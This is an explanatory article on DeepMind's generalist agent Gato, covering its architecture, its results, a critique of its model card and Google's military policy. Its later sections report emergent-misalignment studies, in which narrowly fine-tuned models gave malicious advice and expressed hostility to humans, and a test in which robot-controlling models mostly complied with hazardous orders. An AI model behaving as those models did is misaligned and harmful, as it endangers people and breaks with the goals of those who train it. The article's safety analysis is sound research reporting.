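# The Gato Model Card and Safety Discussion in DeepMind's "A Generalist Agent"

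## What Gato is and how it works

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented on 12 May 2022 in the paper *A Generalist Agent*. Gato uses a single set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training) to play Atari video games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Scott Reed led the project and Nando de Freitas oversaw it. Earlier researchers had often reused one network design across many games but trained separate weights for each. Reed's team wanted a generalist agent, meaning a single model that acts in many kinds of task and environment.

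The paper also has a "Broader Impact" section and, in an appendix, a model card, which is a short standard document about a model's uses and limits. These are included mainly because Gato, unlike a language model, produces motor commands as well as text, and its developers argued that agents acting in the physical world may need new kinds of safeguard. A journal rule may also have played some part. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which later published the paper, requires an impact statement for work that carries a significant risk of harm. But the version of *A Generalist Agent* dated 19 May 2022 already contained the discussion, months before TMLR published the final text. In July 2023, TMLR gave the paper the journal's first Outstanding Certification.

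### One sequence for everything

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. In a language model the tokens are pieces of words. To get the same machinery to move a robot, DeepMind's researchers had to write everything the robot senses and does as tokens as well. They used a different conversion for each kind of data:

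- Text: a standard tool splits it into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, and each piece becomes an integer from 0 to 31,999.
- Images: the picture falls into squares of 16×16 pixels, read left to right and top to bottom like a page. A small image-processing network turns each square into a vector, and each square takes up one place in the sequence.
- Button presses and other discrete choices: these become integers from 0 to 1,023.
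- Continuous numbers, such as joint angles and torques: each is squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 if it lies outside it, then assigned to one of 1,024 equal bins. The bins carry the integers from 32,000 to 33,023.

A torque command of 0.5, for instance, lies three quarters of the way along the range from −1 to 1, so it falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

The order of the data matters as much as its conversion into tokens. Within each time step, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action, and the steps run in chronological order. A whole episode of play or robot work thus becomes one long sequence of alternating observations and actions. In this form, a game of Breakout and a paragraph of English differ only in which tokens appear, so one network can train on both.

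### Training by imitation

DeepMind trained Gato to predict the next token in recorded sequences, with one restriction. The training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mathcal{B}) = -\sum_{b=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)},\dots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of sequences, $L$ is their length (1,024 tokens), and $s_l^{(b)}$ is the token at position $l$ of sequence $b$. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that token given the earlier ones. The mask $m(b,l)$ is 1 if the token is text or a recorded action, and 0 if it is an image patch or a sensor reading.

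Training penalises the network when it gives a low probability to the word or action that comes next in the recordings. If the network gives the recorded action token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds about 0.11. Camera images and sensor readings serve only as input, so Gato is not trained to predict what it will see after it acts.

The formula contains no reward term because Gato was trained by behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate recorded actions instead of learning from reward. Most of the recordings came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, where an agent tries things and receives a score for how well it did. Reward did affect which recordings were used, since for some tasks the team kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. If Gato plays a game well, that is because it imitates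 agents that played well. The researchers noted that the design does not rule out reinforcement learning later.

A known weakness of copying an expert is that a small mistake can put the copier in a situation the expert never got into, where it has no example to follow. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, measured the effect on simulated block stacking with unfamiliar shapes. A network that cloned a teacher's recorded runs succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 56.0% for a network that acted for itself while the teacher supplied the right action for each situation it reached. Gato had only the first kind of training. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), which describes a later generalist built on a language model that also handles images, also reports that supervised training on demonstrations rarely yields an agent robust to its own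 mistakes.

### Prompting by demonstration

The task is often clear from the observations alone, as in Atari, where *Pong* looks nothing like *Space Invaders*. But in other domains, the same simulated arm, with the same sensors and action format, may have to open a drawer in one task and push a button in another, and the first observation may not show which task it is.

DeepMind used prompts, an idea borrowed from language models, to indicate which task Gato should perform. During training, a quarter of the sequences in each batch began with a prompt taken from another episode of the same expert performing the same task. Half of the prompts came from the end of the episode, where the finished result is visible, and half from a random point. The network could lower its loss by using the prompt to identify the task in the rest of the sequence.

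DeepMind's web announcement, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), describes how Gato runs at deployment. An operator supplies a demonstration, which starts the token sequence. The environment returns a first observation, and its tokens are added to the end. Gato samples an action one token at a time, and software converts the finished action into a button press or motor command. The environment then advances one step and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

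Without a demonstration, a model trained by imitation can mistake its own actions for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Reed and de Freitas, illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it reasonably picks each box with probability 1/2. But the opened box held the prize in every recording, so if the model picks box 1 and treats that choice as if the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still 1/2.

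Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, in which the model treats its own past action as evidence about which task it has been given. The formal correction treats the model's own actions as interventions. Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize (a different use of the letter from the weights above) and $a$ for the chosen box. Ordinary conditioning gives $P(\theta \mid a) = 1$ for the chosen box, whereas $P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = 1/2$, because opening a box at random does not move the prize. Gato's training includes no such correction. A successful demonstration at the start of the sequence addresses the problem differently, by supplying the missing fact before Gato has to act. The developers claimed only that this reduces self-delusion, and they left a fuller remedy, instant expert feedback during training, to future work.

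This kind of prompt selects among tasks that Gato has already learned. Demonstrations of new tasks were too long to fit in the sequence, so the team taught Gato new tasks by fine-tuning it instead, which means training it further on a small amount of new data.

### Size, data and scores

Gato has 1.18 billion parameters, or weights, which was small even in 2022. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. The researchers chose about the largest size that could control a robot arm in real time, since a larger network would have been too slow.

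Gato was trained on 604 tasks. Of these, 596 are control tasks, with about 63 million episodes and 1.5 trillion tokens in total. The other eight are datasets of text or of images with text. Control data made up about 85% of what the network was trained on. The tasks are somewhat less varied than their number suggests, since 254 of the control tasks are levels of a single 3D environment, DeepMind Lab. But *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision-making tasks.

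Gato exceeded 50% of expert score on more than 450 tasks. Expert score is a scale on which 0% is a random player and 100% is the specialist agent that supplied the training data, so a score of 50% is halfway between the two and does not directly measure how often Gato succeeds. DeepMind gave the figure as 450 out of 604, but it measured these scores only on the 595 simulated control tasks. Results varied a good deal by domain. Gato passed the 50% mark on 44 of the 45 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 standard Atari games in its training data.

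The real-robot test, which Lee and colleagues had designed a year earlier, was harder. A robot arm faces a red, a blue and a green object and has 20 seconds to put the red one on the blue one, with the green one in the way. Some shapes roll, some have slanted sides, and some need turning over first. In the version relevant here, the five test combinations use kinds of shape that never appear in training. People also find the task difficult. The researchers hired four outsiders to try a simulated version with a game pad, and they succeeded 46.6% of the time.

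| Method | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Gato | 50.2% |
| Specialist that clones successful runs only | 49.0% |
| Hand-written program tuned on the test objects | 51.2% |
| Specialist trained in simulation, then moved to the robot | 51.9% |
| Specialist that also learns which recorded actions worked better | 55.6% |

DeepMind compared Gato with the 49.0% specialist, which is fair because both networks clone successful runs. Lee and colleagues scored each of their policies over 1,000 attempts, at which chance alone moves the average by about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap of 1.2 points makes Gato level with this specialist. Gato did worse than the best specialist, which also learned from failed runs and used reward to estimate how much each recorded action helped, then weighted the actions accordingly. Pure cloning cannot use reward in this way.

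### How much Gato can see at once

Gato's context window holds 1,024 tokens, and images fill it quickly. In the stacking set-up, two cameras each produce a 128×128-pixel image at every step. Gato splits each image into 8 × 8 = 64 patches of 16×16 pixels, so the two images use 128 tokens per step. If the window held only images, it would fit 1,024 / 128 = 8 steps, or 0.4 seconds at the robot's rate of 20 actions a second.

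The true figure is lower because sensor readings and actions also take up tokens. The data table in *A Generalist Agent* lists about 980 million tokens for 15,700 real-robot episodes, which is about 62,400 tokens per episode, or 156 per step at 400 steps an episode. The context window therefore holds six whole steps, or 0.3 seconds. A complete 20-second demonstration is about sixty times as long as the window.

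At deployment the researchers generally added a Transformer-XL memory, which stores the network's internal results from earlier parts of the sequence so that Gato can use information from before the current window. Gato had not trained with this memory. On the physical robot, however, they cut the context to length 1, presumably a single time step, and had the network produce all parts of an action at once to keep up with 20 actions a second. Even then it overran each 0.05-second slot by about 0.01 seconds. The 0.3 seconds therefore applies to the 1,024-token window, not to the context used on the real robot. The shorter context probably hurts stacking less than it would most tasks, since the colours show what goes where in every frame.

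### What a model card is

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages to accompany a released model. They had in mind cases such as commercial face recognition that failed more often on darker-skinned women, a flaw that came to light only after the products were in use. A buyer had no document to consult. Their template has nine parts:

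| Part | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may change performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | Datasets used for testing, why they were chosen, and how they were prepared |
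| Training data | The same for training, or at least the basic make-up of the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and harms, steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, gaps in testing, advice on use |

Mitchell and colleagues' proposal for model cards gives two worked examples, a smile detector and a filter for abusive comments. Both classify images or text, and the main concern with both is whether they make more errors for some groups of people than for others. Gato, by contrast, takes actions, and DeepMind was not deploying it to any users. Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to adapt the card's sections to the model. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, and they recommended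 outside audits alongside it.

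## What the model card permits, forbids and measures

DeepMind's model card, in an appendix to *A Generalist Agent*, lists Gato's primary use as learning a wide variety of tasks from expert demonstrations, such as playing video games, controlling simulated bodies and stacking real blocks. The only intended users are DeepMind's own researchers. Commercial, production and military uses are all out of scope, but only military uses are "strictly prohibited". The card describes commercial and production uses as unintended, which is weaker than forbidding them.

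Gato's model card bans military use, which DeepMind's two closest earlier cards do not mention. One is for Gopher, a language model presented in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021). The other is for Flamingo, a model that takes in images and text and produces text, described in *Flamingo* (Alayrac et al., 2022) about two weeks before Gato appeared. Both cards give research as the primary use, put harmful or deceitful text generation out of scope, and rule out downstream applications unless developers first do more work on safety and fairness. Their restrictions are mostly conditional, whereas extra safety work would not lift Gato's ban. DeepMind gave no reason for the difference, but the most likely one is that Gato can control machines.

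### Whom the ban can bind

Developers normally impose restrictions on outside users through a licence or terms of service. A company that downloads a model accepts the terms, and the developer can sue or cut off access if the company breaks them. DeepMind never released Gato's weights, so there were no outside users to whom the ban could apply. The card also has no licence entry, although Mitchell and colleagues' template has a place for one.

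Only DeepMind is left to enforce the ban, but the card names no one responsible for doing so and sets no consequence for breaking it. The company could also rewrite the ban at any time. The ban applies only to Gato, not to the method. The paper describes the network's dimensions, training settings and data sources in enough detail for another well-funded laboratory to build a similar model, and the ban would not cover that model or DeepMind's own later ones. It does have some value as a public commitment, because staff or journalists could hold the company to it if Gato were used in a military project.

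### Scoring whole episodes

For control tasks, DeepMind reported episode return, the total reward Gato collected in one run of a task. Validation loss, which is the training loss computed on recordings the network has not trained on, is easier to obtain because it doesn't require running a game or a robot. But the researchers found that it did not correlate well with return on tasks they had held out of training.

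"A Generalist Agent" does not explain the mismatch between loss and task success, but it probably arises partly because errors build up. If each step of a 400-step stacking episode is treated as a single choice, a network that gives the expert's choice a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.010 per step, and one that gives it 0.995 has a loss of about 0.005. These losses are close, but the chance of matching the expert at every step is $0.99^{400} \approx 2\%$ for the first network and $0.995^{400} \approx 13\%$ for the second. The loss also does not distinguish the many harmless departures from the expert from those that ruin the attempt, such as opening the gripper at the wrong moment.

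Return was therefore the better choice for measuring skill, but it measures safety poorly because it depends only on what the task's designers chose to reward. In the stacking test, a run where the arm knocks the green object around counts the same as a careful one, as long as the red object ends up on the blue one.

To reduce the effect of chance, the team ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and 200 times on each set of real test blocks. For a pass-or-fail task with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50}$, or about 7 percentage points, with 50 runs and about 3.5 points with 200.

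### One model, three samples, no thresholds

Repeated tests of one network cannot show how much the results depend on that network. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points end up with different weights, and sometimes with different abilities. DeepMind collected the full set of results for only one model, explaining in the card that doing so for several would have cost too much. Each training run occupied 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for about four days, or roughly 25,000 chip-hours. The researchers also reported no statistically significant variation between models on subsets of the tests. They did not state how many models they compared or on which tasks, and a significance test on only a few models would detect only large differences.

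DeepMind took more care over fine-tuning, where the result can depend heavily on which few demonstrations the model gets. For each task, it drew three separate sets of demonstrations, fine-tuned the model on each and averaged the results.

Another appendix describes a scoring method that inflates those scores. During fine-tuning, the team tested the model every 100 training steps, with 10 runs each time, and smoothed the results over five consecutive tests. The final score was the highest smoothed value, which tends to exceed the true success rate because the results are noisy. Fine-tuning lasted 10,000 steps, which allows 20 non-overlapping groups of 50 runs. If a model's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout, the best of those 20 groups would average about 63%. Drawing three sets of demonstrations does not remove this bias, because it affects each set. The bias affects comparisons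 between models that went through the same procedure less than it affects the absolute scores.

The entry for decision thresholds is "N/A". In the template, a threshold is a cut-off, such as the score above which a filter removes a comment. Gato produces no such score, so the entry is correct in that narrow sense. DeepMind could have used it to set a different kind of threshold, such as how reliable Gato had to be before it could control a robot arm near people, but it set none.

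### Gaps and an error

DeepMind advertised captioning and chat in Gato's announcement and in the paper's abstract, but left them out of the model card's intended uses and evaluation entries. The card mentions them in its entry on training data, in a list of what the finished network can do.

| Ability | Intended use in the card | Evaluation in the card | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games and simulated bodies | Yes | Yes | Scores from 50 runs per task |
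| Stacking real blocks | Yes | Yes | Success rates from 200 runs per set of blocks |
| Captioning images | No | No | Three unselected captions per picture, with no score |
| Chat | No | No | Hand-picked dialogues, with no score |

The researchers called these abilities "rudimentary" and noted that Gato's replies were often superficial or wrong. For example, Gato's three sample captions for one photograph of a man describe him as holding a plate of food, a banana and a slice of cake, respectively. It is defensible to leave such weak abilities out of the intended uses, but harder to defend leaving them out of the evaluation, because the concerns that model cards were invented to address apply most directly to text and images. Many of the captions describe people, and DeepMind did not check whether they were less accurate for some groups than for others. It had the means to check, since Alayrac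 and colleagues had just reported Flamingo's caption quality separately by gender and skin tone.

Gato's card has no entry for results by combinations of factors, although the template includes one. Its entry for single factors refers readers to scores by task domain and by model size. DeepMind listed several factors that might change performance, including the agent's embodiment (its body or interface), the amount and variety of training data, and the skill of the expert in the recordings and prompts. The shorter list of factors that the team reported on omits embodiment. All the real-world tests used a Sawyer arm, so they don't indicate how Gato would perform with another type.

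The same entry wrongly lists a stacking test called Skill Mastery among three sets of results on out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks unlike those in the training data. Skill Mastery tests the model on the same object shapes used in training, and the paper describes its tasks as in-distribution. Gato succeeded 75.6% of the time, against 74.6% for a specialist, but this result came from an earlier version of Gato's architecture. A reader who relied on the card would mistake 75.6% for a score on unfamiliar tasks, when Gato scored 50.2% with unfamiliar shapes.

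Having the arm stack the blue object on the green one is a better example of an unfamiliar task, because every stacking episode in Gato's original training data had red going on blue. After fine-tuning that included 500 human demonstrations of the new task, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network that learned the task from scratch succeeded in 0.5%.

### From May to November 2022

The model card and the Broader Impact section are worded essentially the same in the 19 May 2022 version of *A Generalist Agent* and the November 2022 version published in TMLR. Both versions contain the mislabelled stacking test. The main addition in the November version is a section on engineering limitations. In it, DeepMind's researchers discuss Gato's short context window and the shortage of recorded control data, which, unlike text, cannot be gathered from the web. They also report that in early tests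 on new environments, showing Gato a demonstration in the prompt brought no significant improvement.

The safety text therefore changed very little over six months and a journal's review. The journal's Outstanding Certification is also not evidence that outsiders audited the card. According to TMLR's news page, Raia Hadsell, a co-author who advised on Gato's robotics work, was an editor-in-chief of the journal until January 2024, about six months after the award.

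### Google's military policy since 2018

DeepMind has not revised the paper since November 2022, so it still contains the military ban. The ban was stricter from the start than the policy of DeepMind's owner, Google. In its 2018 AI principles, Google ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but promised to keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Google's principles would have allowed a search-and-rescue robot for an army, but the model card would have barred using Gato to control it.

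Google removed its list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was one of the two executives who explained the change. In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google cited a global competition for leadership in AI. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The revised text, *Our AI Principles*, mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. Google now commits to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with "appropriate human oversight" and in line with international law and human rights. Google can now approve a weapons project that the old list would have ruled out automatically, if it judges that the benefits are large enough.

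In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of general-purpose models, in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. On 1 May the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, EconoTimes reported in *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Gemini was already on the Pentagon's general AI portal when ChatGPT and Grok joined it in August, according to Vincent's *Grok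 and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

The April contract sets limits: the two sides agreed that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to reporting by The Information cited in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. But Google cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions. It must also help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google says it remains committed to the limits, while critics argue that the language behind them is not legally binding, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Even if it were binding, it would permit more than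 the 2018 principles did, because it allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight, a term the reported wording does not define.

In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Google's published principles did not require it to withdraw.

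Some of DeepMind's staff have left over the change. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, another former researcher, describes a failed attempt to stop the Pentagon agreement from inside the company and recalls Hassabis insisting that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". If Hassabis meant since February 2025, the public text partly supports him, because the passage on human oversight still had the same wording when ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles* recorded it in September 2026. However, the principles in force when DeepMind published Gato included a promise not to build weapons, which Google has since removed.

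## The risks DeepMind described and the safeguards it reported

DeepMind named six risks, some in the Broader Impact section and some in the model card. It reported a concrete safeguard for only two and published no safety test for any of them.

| Risk | Where DeepMind raised it | Safeguard it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content learned from web data | Both texts | A filter for sexually explicit content |
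| Physical harm from misuse or malfunction | Model card | Measures taken by the designers of the robot environments |
| Misplaced trust in a robot that seems human | Broader Impact | None |
| Exploitation by bad actors | Broader Impact | None beyond the card's limits on use |
| Behaviour carried into the wrong setting | Broader Impact | None; a call for research |
| AGI safety becoming harder across many embodiments | Broader Impact | None; several research directions |

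*A Generalist Agent* described the tools for reducing harm from generalist agents as underdeveloped and called for more research before anyone deployed such agents.

### Harmful content from web data

About 15% of Gato's training data was text or images with text, much of it from the web. These datasets contain racist, sexist and otherwise harmful material, as DeepMind acknowledged in the model card, and Gato learned to imitate it along with the rest of its training data.

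The team filtered out sexually explicit content, as Alayrac and colleagues had done for Flamingo, and said it took no other steps to address bias in this data. Such a filter doesn't remove racist jokes or stereotyped captions. In the Broader Impact section, DeepMind referred readers to earlier papers on language models, including those on Gopher and Flamingo, because Gato raises similar concerns. But test results for those models don't show how often Gato produces harmful text, since Gato is far smaller and learned mostly from control data.

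In a robot, bias can affect actions as well as words. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. Because that experiment used a few tasks unlike those robots perform around people, the 2024 study tested language models on more realistic ones, such as deciding how close to come to a person, which facial expression to show, and how to act in a rescue or at home. Gato's only real-world task was stacking blocks, which gives social bias little opportunity to affect the robot's actions. The concern applies more to later robots that work among people.

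### Physical harm

DeepMind left physical safety to the designers of the robot environments and did not describe the measures those designers took. Common safety measures for robots include limits on speed and force, a bounded work area and an emergency stop.

Putting these protections outside the network makes engineering sense because a force limit in the arm's controller works whatever the network outputs, including outputs nobody foresaw. But the limit is part of one laboratory's equipment, so anyone who ran the same network on another robot would have to build it again. A force limit also cannot prevent dangerous actions that take no unusual force, such as putting a metal spoon in a microwave oven.

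Google DeepMind's later robot models, the Gemini Robotics family, have an additional layer meant to catch dangers of this kind. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV tests, in which a model judges the safety of scenes and written scenarios, some drawn from real injury reports. A model's score is the share of its answers that match human judgement. The specialised robot model and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same.

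*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents a second version of the ASIMOV tests, with video and tasks involving physical constraints. Models performed differently depending on whether the danger appeared in text or another form, and such systems still fell short of the industrial standards for how reliably a safety function must work. The tests also measure judgement more than behaviour. A model can correctly label an action as dangerous and still carry it out when controlling a robot.

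In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and restarted it once the area was clear. Google DeepMind does not treat such stopping as sufficient. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature in the 1.5 models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends separate controllers, specific to each robot, to prevent collisions and limit force. The company has therefore kept the approach it took with Gato, in which the equipment guards against collisions, and added a model that reasons about danger. Gato did not reason about danger, so the ASIMOV scores do not show how safe it was.

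### Self-delusion

"A Generalist Agent" discusses one possible cause of malfunction, self-delusion, in its coverage of related work, outside the safety text. Self-delusion occurs when a model mistakes its own actions for evidence, and a calculation shows how large the resulting error can be.

Suppose a robot must either open a drawer or push a button, and the two tasks are equally likely. In the expert's recordings, the first move is to the left with probability 0.9 when the task is the drawer and 0.1 when it is the button. A model that does not know the task moves left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is a coin toss. If it does move left and then reads that move as if the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

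$$P(\text{drawer} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

The model now assigns the drawer task a probability of 90%, up from 50%, although it has gained no new information. If it had moved right, it would now assign 90% to the button task.

The error also reinforces itself. If the same probabilities apply to the next move, the model goes left again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a second left move raises its confidence to about 99%. The robot then pursues one task with near certainty, and half the time it is the wrong one. Ortega and colleagues concluded that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. For example, the next camera image is evidence of which task the robot has been given if that image would look different under the two tasks.

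A demonstration at the start makes the error much smaller. If a recording of the drawer opening raises the model's confidence in that task to 99%, a left move then raises it to 99.9%, and an unlucky right move lowers it to about 92%. The false evidence shifts the model's confidence by at most about 7 percentage points, compared with 40 without the demonstration. If the model were certain of the task, its own actions would not shift its confidence at all.

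Ortega and colleagues noted that self-delusion is also less of a problem when the observations reveal the task, as in Atari and the stacking test. On the real robot, Gato's context was so short that it probably held no earlier actions to misread. Self-delusion was therefore a bigger concern in simulated tasks that look alike. DeepMind did not report how often Gato pursued the wrong task, with or without a demonstration.

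### Misplaced trust and bad actors

In one sentence of the Broader Impact section, DeepMind's researchers warned that a physical body could lead users to attribute human qualities to the agent (anthropomorphise it) and so to trust it when it malfunctions. Someone who watches a robot arm pick out a red block and place it on a blue one might assume that it would also notice a hand in the way. Gato learned stacking from recordings of another network doing the task, so it probably learned nothing about hands.

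*RoboCat* (2023), which describes a DeepMind robot agent built on Gato, adds that training on human demonstrations can make a robot seem more human, and that people may then underestimate the ordinary dangers of working near machinery. This risk applies less to Gato, whose original robot data came from other AI agents. DeepMind deployed neither system to users, so it had no evidence about how much people would trust them.

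DeepMind did not explain how bad actors might exploit an embodied agent. Such people could take advantage of a person's trust in the robot or have the robot do something harmful. DeepMind did not train Gato to refuse requests, and the model continues whatever sequence the operator starts, so the card's restrictions on use were the only obstacle to misuse that DeepMind described.

Later robot models can take orders in plain language, which makes this kind of misuse easier to test. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which it repeatedly asked three AI models controlling real two-armed robots to perform five hazardous tasks. According to Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026), the models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each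 model was asked to do each task 20 times, which means that model refused that task every time and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals.

In a trial without a refusal, the model may still have tried and failed to complete the task. The result supports DeepMind's general worry about robots and bad actors, but it is weaker evidence about Gato itself, because Gato's arm did not follow written instructions. To make the arm do something new, a bad actor would have needed access to Gato's weights, as well as demonstrations for fine-tuning.

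### Fighting games and the wrong context

Transfer occurs when training on one task affects behaviour in another. Researchers usually want it because it reduces the data a model needs for each new task. DeepMind pointed out that transfer could also carry behaviour into the wrong context, such as fighting learned from an arcade game. The risk arises because a single set of weights produces all of Gato's behaviour. In the card's entry on future work, the researchers added that they did not understand well how the mix of training data interacts with the different actions available to the agent at test time.

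Gato could not replay a punch from a game on the robot arm, because joystick moves and motor commands use different tokens. Harmful transfer from a game would have to be more abstract, such as a tendency to move quickly towards anything that resembles an opponent. Literal copying is easier to imagine between a simulated body and the real arm, since both use the same tokens for continuous numbers. DeepMind measured whether transfer helped Gato to learn new tasks, but not whether it caused unwanted behaviour. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which presented a later generalist agent, repeated the warning about aggressive game behaviour but said that no known work had demonstrated transfer across domains.

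The closest experimental evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 with language models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result on OpenAI's GPT-4o and extended the tests to 12 open models.

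Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, ran an experiment with images, which made their data closer to Gato's mix. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that handles text and images, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated photographs, and another AI model rated how misaligned each answer was from 0 to 100. The average score rose from about 1 before the fine-tuning to 71 after it. On unrelated questions without images, the fine-tuned model scored 41, so a text-only check would have underestimated the damage.

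These scores exaggerate the model's typical behaviour, because Gulati and Raval counted only the worst of three answers to each question. They also report that a training set with just 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12. But they give the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the effect is easier to avoid than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it emerges late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers can often prevent it by stopping earlier. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training examples, such as from requests for advice to coding tasks, significantly reduced misalignment. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026),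 the effect is usually strongest when the model is tested on the same kind of task it was trained on. Playing an arcade game and controlling a robot arm differ in both format and task, which suggests that transfer between them would be weak.

The research therefore supports DeepMind's general point that narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere, but it does not confirm the arcade example. The fine-tuning partly undid GPT-4o and Gemma's earlier training to give helpful and harmless answers, but Gato had no such training. Hitting an opponent is also correct play in a fighting game, whereas the fine-tuning examples were harmful in themselves. The experiments also measured text answers, not motor commands.

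### AGI safety and the proposed remedies

The final risk concerns technical AGI safety, the study of how to keep highly capable AI systems from causing serious harm. DeepMind's researchers wrote that this may become harder with agents that operate in many embodiments, but they did not explain why. One plausible reason is that following a rule such as "keep away from people" requires different motor commands in each body, so a successful test on a robot arm is weak evidence that the agent would follow the rule in a humanoid robot or a vehicle. An agent that can use many machines would also have more ways to cause harm if its goals were wrong.

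The Broader Impact section proposes several directions for research. Preference learning trains a model on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In the usual method, the model gives behaviours A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and adjusts them to fit the formula

$$P(\text{people prefer } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. A developer can then train the agent to seek high scores. Gato's training had no reward term, so this would have required a different training method. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) describes one, in which a generalist robot agent learns from recorded data with rewards. According to its Broader Impact section, most of the safety concerns raised about Gato also apply to this work, but rewards allow alignment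 with human preferences to be applied more directly.

Uncertainty modelling means having the agent estimate its own uncertainty, so that it can stop or ask for help. Self-delusion, in which the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence, would undermine this. A robot set to ask for help whenever its confidence in the task is below 80% would correctly ask at 50%. If it acted first and made this mistake, its confidence would rise to 90% and it would continue without asking.

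Value alignment is the broader aim of making an agent's goals match what people want, and DeepMind suggested that methods developed for language models might extend to generalist agents. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) adapts one such method, which guides a language model with written principles, for use in robots. Software generates rules for a robot, then amends them so that its judgements agree more closely with human ones on the original ASIMOV tests.

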